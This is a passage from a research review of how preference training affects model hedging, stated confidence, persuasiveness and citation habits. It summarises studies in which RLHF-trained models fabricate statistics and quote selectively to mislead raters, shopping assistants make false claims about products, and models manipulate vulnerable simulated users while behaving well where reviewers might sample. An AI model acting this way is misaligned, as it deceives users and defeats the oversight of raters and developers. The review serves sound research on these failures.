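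To see how people respond, Zhou and colleagues invented an AI agent called Marvin that answered questions about obscure capital cities. In the first version of the task, 25 people saw a question and only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on both strengthened replies and plain statements nearly 90% of the time, and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged replies.

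This is good evidence that a confident tone affects readers' judgements of accuracy, because the replies differed only in their opening words. Readers were barely more likely to accept Marvin's answer when it began with "I'm certain" than when it was stated plainly, but most did not accept a hedged answer. A model can therefore sound certain to readers just by not hedging.

The contrast with moral reasoning may be explained by what people had to go by. Marvin's players probably did not know the capital and had only the tone to judge from, whereas the people who judged moral verdicts could consult their own views. Ordinary users fall somewhere in between, and presumably rely more on tone when they know less about the subject.

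False confidence also made players' later decisions worse. In a second version of the task, players saw whole answers over 50 rounds, gaining a point for relying on a correct one and losing a point for relying on a wrong one. When Marvin's hedges always marked its wrong answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In another group, Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, and players made the right decision in only 86% of the rounds where its wording was accurate. Five unnecessary hedges had no such effect, and players in that condition made the right decision 98% of the time once the wording became accurate.

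Newer models use more markers of certainty and uncertainty, at least when researchers ask for them. Park and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explain moral judgements, and asked them to state their certainty in two of the three prompts. Words of certainty appeared in roughly 35–50% of the explanations and hedges in 24–48%.

### Hedges in preference data

If readers avoid hedged answers, raters might reject them too. Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for hedges (expressions of uncertainty) and strengtheners (expressions of certainty). Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. When the two texts in a pair differed in their markers, hedged texts were chosen 9% less often than plain ones and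 8% less often than strengthened ones. The raters therefore showed a slight bias against expressions of uncertainty, but no preference for expressions of certainty.

Even a preference this slight can make a model hedge much less. If raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than equally good plain ones, the odds of their choosing a hedged answer would be 0.91 to 1. Under the tilting formula in the first section, a model that initially hedged in 20% of its answers would then hedge in about 9% of them when β is 0.1, and in under 4% when β is 0.05.

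But nobody knows whether the answers were equally good. A response containing "I'm not sure" may come from a model that did not know the answer, and raters may have rejected it for being unhelpful or wrong.

Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic doubt that the choices may not express preferences at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave essentially random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording changes the answer. Others have a stable view of something the researcher did not intend to measure. A rater asked which answer is more "helpful" may be judging which is more informative, more comforting or easier to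 act on.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters' consistency before training on the data, by showing them the same item twice, rewording it or reversing the order of the answers. In two existing datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those figures concern harm and values, where opinions are unusually unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

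When raters have no preference between two answers, choosing at random weakens every signal in the data without favouring any style, but choosing by tone creates a bias. Suppose that in 20% of pairs a rater cannot tell which answer is correct and picks the more confident one three times out of four, while tone makes no difference in the other 80%. The confident answer then wins 55% of all comparisons, even if no rater likes confident prose. As the example in the first section showed, that is enough for training to make a style dominant. No one has yet run these consistency checks on judgements of style.

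### Reward models and stated confidence

The reward link is easier to test than the rater link because researchers can compare a reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer. Zhou and colleagues used an OpenAssistant reward model, trained on the four datasets described above, to score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86.

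These gaps are surprisingly large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means that a plain statement should beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time, but in the data plain texts won only slightly more often. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern. It may also have produced odd scores because the test responses, built from stock openings such as "I think it's", differed so much from the longer texts it was trained on.

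Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, expressed confidence in numbers instead of words. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even if the benchmark's creators had marked that answer as the worse of its pair. Adding a high number to the worse answer and a low number to the better one made the models pick the worse answer much more often. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias in its implicit reward.

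This is strong evidence that a reward model can favor confidence regardless of content. It is less clear that this bias comes from human preferences. As Leng and colleagues point out, preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so the bias must have carried over from something else. It may come from raters' dislike of hedging, or from the resemblance between a high number at the end of a text and a good grade. A stated confidence score is also very different from a confident tone, although the scores from the OpenAssistant model suggest that wording matters too.

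### From the reward to the model

To test whether training passes the bias on, Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models: a base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with RLHF. When asked for expressions of certainty, the first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, but that comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. The GPT-3 comparison does, but it covers only one family of closed models, whose training may have differed in other respects.

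Leng and colleagues found a similar shift in stated confidence when they asked two models multiple-choice questions before and after preference training. The models' confidence scores were spread over much of the scale after SFT but clustered near the top after preference training, which was RLHF for one model and DPO for the other.

High confidence is a fault only when accuracy does not match it. Researchers measure this with calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in 9 of 12 tests. Accuracy had improved, in one case from 55% to 74% on school-level mathematics problems, so some of the extra confidence was justified. For Mistral 7B, most changes were very small.

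Their most informative comparison is between two training runs that used the same starting model and the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one that the researchers had corrected so that high confidence raised the reward for good answers and lowered it for bad ones. With the ordinary reward model, when Llama 3 answered directly, its correct answers were only slightly more likely than chance to have higher confidence scores than its incorrect ones on all six sets of questions. With the corrected reward model, calibration error was lower on all six. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.40 compared with 0.55.

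Only the reward differed, so the reward must have caused the difference. This supports a link between optimization and stated confidence, but only in one small model whose prompts explicitly asked it to state its confidence. It doesn't show how much the same process affects ordinary prose, where a model expresses confidence through its choice of words.

Hosking and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence about prose. Of the five models they compared, Llama 2 13B Chat was the most assertive at any given level of quality, and Cohere's Command 52B was the least. Llama 2 was trained with RLHF. Command also learned from preference scores, but it did not generate new answers for scoring during that training. The two models come from different companies and differ in size, base model and data, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem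 in the experiment that opens the next section.

### Whether hedges track a model's confidence

A confident tone would do little harm if models used it only when they had good grounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain its verdict and give an uncertainty score. They adjusted the uncertainty scores to fit GPT-4's accuracy on other statements, and scored the assertiveness of each explanation with a version of GPT-4o they had trained on human ratings. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was 0.3, so an explanation's tone was a poor guide to how sure the model was.

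They also asked 467 Americans to rate the assertiveness of such explanations. The ratings correlated fairly well with the automatic scores (0.59) but hardly at all with the model's certainty (0.15). The second figure exaggerates the mismatch, because GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation into a more assertive version and a less assertive one, which would weaken any natural connection between tone and certainty.

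A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. Perhaps it writes "likely" where a person would write "possibly", and a user could learn to interpret its hedges. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers did not contradict the sentence. Then, for each hedge, they averaged the confidence of all the sentences where the model used it.

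The averages for different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation was 8% of their mean in Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 8% and 29% in the other models. The same hedge also stood for different levels of confidence in different subjects. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges across question sets came from counting "no hedge" as one of the markers. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these models, the choice of hedge conveys very little beyond the presence of one.

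All of this concerns finished models. Liu and Cohan did not compare versions before and after preference training, so the poor match between hedges and confidence may have existed before that training.

### The complaint that chatbots hedge too much

Many users have the opposite complaint, that chatbot answers contain too many warnings and don't take a position. Both complaints can be right because they are mostly about different kinds of text. The evidence of too little hedging comes largely from factual questions with short answers, while excessive hedging appears in advice and opinion.

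When given no instruction about tone, Llama 2 answered the sloe gin question with excessive caution. It warned that making sloe gin at home might be illegal in some places and that some recipes may contain toxic ingredients, and it advised against trying without proper knowledge. These warnings are about risk and the law, not the model's confidence in the recipe, so a text can be full of them and still express no doubt about its facts. Hosking and colleagues had run Llama 2 with a standing instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, which may account for some of the caution. When told to be assertive, the model gave a reminder to consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol, then began listing the ingredients.

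*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguished two kinds of hedging. Genuine markers tie a claim to evidence or limit its force, as in "some studies suggest" or "may". Performed hesitancy sounds thoughtful but doesn't limit any specific claim, as when a writer calls a matter complex without elaborating.

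The models used 0.114 performed markers per sentence, twice the rate of either human group. Their rate of genuine markers was 0.242, between the experts' 0.283 and the other writers' 0.182. They also left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for the experts and 8% for the other writers. At least in essays, then, the models used genuine hedges but also added many empty ones. This fits Reinhart and colleagues' earlier observation that the GPT-4o models used some softening words more often than people did.

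Bakhshi combines these counts into a score for how far rhetoric outruns knowledge:

divergence = rhetorical devices per sentence × performed markers per sentence ÷ (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

The models averaged 0.017, the experts 0.009 and the other writers 0.012. However, the formula does not measure what a writer knows. Its denominator varies only from about 1.18 to 1.28 between the groups, so the score depends almost entirely on rhetorical devices and performed hesitancy. Bakhshi used a language model for the counting and did not systematically check its counts against those of human coders. The prompts also included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may well have produced some of the hedging.

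Preference training could plausibly encourage both confidence and caution, because developers ask raters for more than one thing. One of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless", has two goals in its name. A rater looking for a helpful answer to a factual question may reject "I'm not sure", while a rater looking for harm may choose the answer with the most warnings. An essay may even seem more expert because it calls its subject complex, in which case performed hesitancy would itself be a credibility cue. These are guesses, since none of the researchers cited here measured warnings or performed hesitancy in the same model before and after preference training.

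### Training models to hedge when they are unsure

Making models hedge more often would not help if they hedged right and wrong answers equally often. The remedies therefore try to tie expressed confidence to something that predicts whether the answer is right.

Leng and colleagues have two. The first is the corrected reward model described above. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training. The procedure removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what is left, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

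adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Stated confidence here ranges from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse, so the model earns more reward by stating low confidence. Both methods lowered calibration error in most tests and barely changed the models' scores on general conversation benchmarks.

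Neither method requires a set of correct answers, which makes both cheap, but the reward must then serve as a substitute for correctness. If raters overlook errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues found, some of those answers will receive too high a reward, and the model will learn to express high confidence in them.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do not use a reward. They ask a model the same question ten times and calculate, for each answer, the share of the others that are consistent with it. They turn that share into a phrase such as "possible" (40–55%), "likely" (55–70%) or "certain" (more than 90%), using research on how people interpret these words. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and they use the results for further supervised fine-tuning of the first model. It can then produce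 a suitable hedge in a single reply.

Success is scored by how closely the confidence a reader would hear in an answer matches the model's consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Three open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before this training. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to 0.55–0.59, but the training raised them to 0.71–0.79. The largest model lost between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

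Because the method judges certainty by consistency, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain. The method has so far worked on short factual questions, though some of the results read strangely. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." That may accurately describe the model's confidence, but few people would choose it over a confident name. If raters mark such answers down, later rounds of ordinary preference training would tend to remove the hedges. Zhou and colleagues suggest also changing the preference data, by adding more examples of well-placed doubt and by training raters to notice their own bias against it.

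## Answers that convince without being more correct

If raters reward whatever persuades them, preference training could make a model better at winning approval without making it better at its task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models and measuring how well people judged each model's output just before and just after RLHF. Both versions had already had SFT, so the comparison tests the optimization link directly. It also bears on the reader link, because people judged the results.

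### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used reading questions from QuALITY, whose passages are about 5,000 tokens long on average. Wen and colleagues gave each question two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was to write Python programs that solve puzzles from APPS, which have an average of 34 tests each. Both tasks have known answers, so the researchers could check whether people's judgements were right.

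For reading they used Llama 2 7B, after SFT on 531 examples, and for programming DeepSeek-Coder 7B, after SFT on 2,148. They then trained the models against three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, fitted to people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions;
- a general reward model for reading, fitted to 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of Arena;
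- for programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 if it did not.

Wen and colleagues designed the programming reward, which uses no preference data, to imitate their raters. In a pilot study, the raters had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the raters' judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

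Thirty-five teachers, writers, editors and students judged the arguments and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them, and earned more for correct judgements. Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute would take about a quarter of an hour, so the raters who had three minutes had to search for the relevant part or rely on the argument.

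### Accuracy, approval and false positives

RLHF made raters approve more outputs and misjudge more of them:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

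True accuracy hardly moved. With the Chatbot Arena reward, Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points.

A false positive is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as right. Before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters accepted 41% of its wrong answers to reading questions. Afterwards they accepted 65%. Wen and colleagues describe this as an increase of 24.1%, and the one in programming as 18.3%, but both figures are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%.

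Each comparison of false positive rates uses about 100 questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 percentage points either way, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

The rate could also rise because raters had become more generous towards every answer, right or wrong. The other figures make it possible to check. If A is the share of answers that raters approve, E the share they misjudge and C the share that are correct, then

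share wrong but approved = (A + E − C) ÷ 2

share correct and approved = (A − E + C) ÷ 2

With the Chatbot Arena reward, the approval rate rose by 9.4 points and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. Nearly all the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers. The share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, and the share that were correct and approved rose by 0.1. The same is true in programming if accuracy there did not change.

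Carelessness is unlikely to explain the higher error rates. Raters used their full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Accuracy went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On reading questions the arguments were often unconvincing, since the reward didn't depend on them. RLHF therefore makes wrong answers persuasive only when the reward favours something that also persuades people.

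### Changes of content and changes of register

In the reading task, the model's arguments changed most clearly in the evidence they used. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model explained in its own words why publishers would gain. Afterwards, it presented figures for the benefit to the British and Australian economies as quotations. Wen and colleagues describe these figures as fabricated. A rater agreed with the answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

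The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented before RLHF was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, it also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up. The earlier version might begin by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, while the later one usually argued for the same option throughout and made subtler reasoning errors.

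After RLHF, the programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed those tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the raters' first test. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

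Most of these change the content rather than the register, since a new statistic or the removal of a contradiction alters what a text claims. The quotations and figures affect both, because they add claims and also make the text seem credible to a hurried reader who hasn't yet checked them. The code is a weak example of authoritative style. Its errors were harder to find, but there is no sign that raters admired it for looking expert.

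Wen and colleagues did not count hedges, nominalizations or other features of register. In several of their published examples, the arguments from before and after RLHF both open with "I think Answer B is right", so training evidently did not remove that hedge. To find out how much of the effect came from style, someone would have to rewrite the arguments in a different tone while keeping the claims the same, as Park and colleagues did with moral reasoning.

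### The missing passage

The most serious criticism comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage during RLHF. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could not check whether a quotation was genuine.

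The model in training received the passage, but the code cut it to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model was mostly guessing. The pre-RLHF version supplied with the code chose option B 88.5% of the time, and when the critics repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Accuracy in the original experiment fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance.

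Under these conditions, training could improve little except how good an argument sounded. This is a serious weakness in the evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally make sure that a model could see the text it was asked about. It is less damaging to the narrower claim about style, which is that training that could reward only plausibility produced arguments that real people found more plausible, including people who had the passage in front of them.

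Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluation also involves limited information. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that cannot check everything, but a weaker one of hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper mentions neither choice.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as it had in the original. So the newer model or the new prompts had changed the result even with the passages cut short, but the researchers did not establish which.

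Reward hacking means scoring better on a reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. The critics of Wen and colleagues assume it hasn't happened if accuracy doesn't fall. But answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays flat, and that is most of what Wen and colleagues reported. The critics used no human raters, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were easier or harder to catch.

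Both effects could occur together. Suppose training raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and also raises the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 100 answers, raters would accept about 20 wrong ones, compared with 24 before, even though each error would be harder to spot.

The critics did not rerun the other two versions. The task-specific reward model has the same flaw, and its training data also left out the passage. For the programming task, the code cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code. If so, the programs became less readable for reasons that had little to do with what raters overlook.

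### Models that had the facts

Later experiments avoid some of these problems. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B acted as shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and supplied the preferences, so the raters in training were simulated. Liang and colleagues measured how satisfied the customer was at the end of the conversation, and separately how well the purchase had turned out:

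- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the second score fell below zero, meaning that a customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the televisions on offer did.

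*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such assistants claimed that a product had a feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B said it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the table gave no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model assigned to the facts suggest that it still tracked them after RLHF, so in this setting it learned to make false claims despite having the information it needed to answer correctly.

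The same work sorts misleading language into types, some of which resemble credibility cues. "Weasel words", for example, are vague attributions such as "many experts say", which sound authoritative but commit the writer to nothing. Human raters hardly agreed on which replies contained each type, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts of false claims about products are therefore much firmer evidence than any count of these types.

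A judge with all the relevant information can also become unreliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each problem and solution in full. The trained model's accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's own 67% to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less. This may partly reconcile the conflicting results on QuALITY, because the same reward can improve a model early in training and make it worse later. However, the study used no human raters, and a model may miss different errors than a person would.

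The source of the feedback also matters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on end users' reactions can teach a model to manipulate them. They doubt only that the experiment by Wen and colleagues is good evidence about training on paid raters' judgements. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found such manipulation with simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

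### What a reward for persuasion selects

The fabricated statistics suggest that apparent evidence persuades people more than tone does. A much larger experiment also suggests this, although it aimed at persuasion from the start. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They trained a reward model on changes of opinion in 56,283 conversations, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This method leaves the language model unchanged, but like RLHF it shifts the output towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

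For two open Llama models, the selection moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and added an average of 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 dialogues chosen for their persuasiveness made no detectable difference. Among the eight prompting strategies tested, those that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade more, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

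Tone may still have contributed, since Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary it separately. But if rewarding a model for persuasiveness mainly selects for dense factual claims, its answers would sound expert because they are full of apparent facts, and removing confident adverbs would do little to correct that.

### Better-equipped raters

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, so they could not say whether more of either would have prevented the extra errors. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues gave raters more information by showing the simulated customer what would probably happen after the purchase before asking for a rating. The assistant learned to admit that no television had 8K resolution, and the purchase score rose above zero. In a study with human users, people were more satisfied and made better purchases when the assistant had been trained this way.

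Learning the right answer afterwards also helps people judge an adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with a model told to argue for a given answer. When they were not told the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right 38%. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the wrong assistant 21% of the time and the right one 67%. Practice alone did not teach them to recognize bad advice, which is discouraging for raters who seldom find out whether their judgements were correct.

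An opposing argument can partly replace that feedback. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technical developments. Among people who heard it defend only one of two statements, possibly the false one, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Among those who read a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and neither condition involved any training.

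Kenton and colleagues trained with an opponent, a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two points higher than without the critic. But in early runs the critic, too, exploited the judge's stylistic preferences. The judge favoured length, so the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words.

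## Citations as a sign of credibility

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, invented statistics persuaded raters who had little time to check them. Citations could have the same effect. A link after a sentence suggests that the reader could check the claim, but most readers never do. If raters reward links without opening them, preference training could teach a model to add more citations without improving their quality.

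### Votes on answers with web sources

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a preference in votes from the public. Between March and May 2025, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that could search the web collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, while the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

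The votes were subjective but not random. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

To see what the votes favoured, Miroyan and colleagues added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as Chatbot Arena does when it corrects its rankings for style:

log odds that A beats B = strength of model A − strength of model B + γ × (normalized difference in citations)

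The strengths account for how often each model wins overall. The coefficient γ measures how much voters favor the answer with more citations, beyond what the two models' records would predict. One unit of the normalized difference is presumably one standard deviation (a typical gap between two answers), not a single citation.

The coefficient γ for the number of citations was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the votes. The worked example in the first section had the same slight preference, which training could turn into a dominant style. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, which corresponds to 58%.

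Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. They downloaded the cited pages for about 780 conversations and had a Gemini model label each source as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a response with an extra unit of either would win about 57% of the votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations led to a page on a related subject or accompanied a claim that went slightly beyond what the source said, so a user would have had to read the page closely to notice the mismatch.

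Users also favoured answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow (coefficient 0.073), blogs and community platforms such as Substack (0.061), and social media such as TikTok (0.057), but disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). These effects are small, equivalent to winning between 48% and 52% of votes, and don't suggest that users were looking for prestigious references. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and concluded that Wikipedia was often too broad or out of date for the question. For example, one answer cited it for sports news and lost to an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages.

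All these figures are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. A model that reads more pages may cite more sources and also give fuller answers. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one, but the larger context added both length and citations to its answers. The top-ranked reasoning models, meanwhile, tended to cite fewer sources than similar models without reasoning.

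### Researchers as raters

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with expert raters. Most of the data came from a website where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, described in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Hou and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers, and another 169 from the ResearchQA collection, made by 31 annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. Both groups could consult the cited sources.

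They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they defined as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites five papers once each has a diversity of 2.32. If it cites each of those papers twice, the number of citations doubles but the diversity stays the same. The analysis also held constant the answer's length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

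| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Mismatches between text and reference list | not measured | −10.1 |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |

Experts preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations. They also penalized mismatches, such as a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list. This was sensible, but it doesn't show that they checked the sources, because a mismatch is visible without opening them. The ResearchQA figures come from a small sample and two models, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

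### Why the two groups of raters differ

The results conflict less than they appear to. Miroyan and colleagues use "number of citations" and "number of cited sources" interchangeably, and an answer that cites more sources usually has more diverse citations too. Hou and colleagues found that experts liked this diversity but disliked a larger number of citations at a given level of diversity, which often means citing the same few papers repeatedly.

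Answer length probably explains some of the remaining conflict. Longer answers usually contain more citations, and Miroyan and colleagues do not report controlling for length when they estimated the citation coefficients, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for longer answers. This could also explain why irrelevant citations seemed to help almost as much as supporting ones, since a longer answer has room for more of both.

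The tasks also differed. SciArena gave both models the same 30 extracts from papers, so an extra citation could not show that a model had searched more thoroughly. On Search Arena, each model ran its own searches, and a user could reasonably take a long list of sources as a sign of effort. SciArena also removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from the answers to keep it from influencing votes.

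Finally, researchers may be harder to impress than the general public. They read citations routinely and may see four references after an obvious statement as padding. This is plausible, but no one has had both groups rate the same answers, so the effect of expertise cannot be separated from the effects of the task and the analysis. It therefore remains uncertain whether raters reward citations themselves. Public votes favour answers with more citations, but no one has shown that this preference would hold if length and content stayed the same.

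### LLM judges and reference lists

Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs of answers without being able to open the sources. On the SciArena pairs, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained as a reward model, penalized additional citations by 12.8 points and Llama 3.3 by 2.1, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3 showed no significant preference about the number of citations. On the ResearchQA pairs, the human annotators penalized mismatches between the text and the reference list, but the models did not.

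Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones or scrambling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Oddly, every judge penalized wrong years in the past more than impossible years in the future. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, lowered preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

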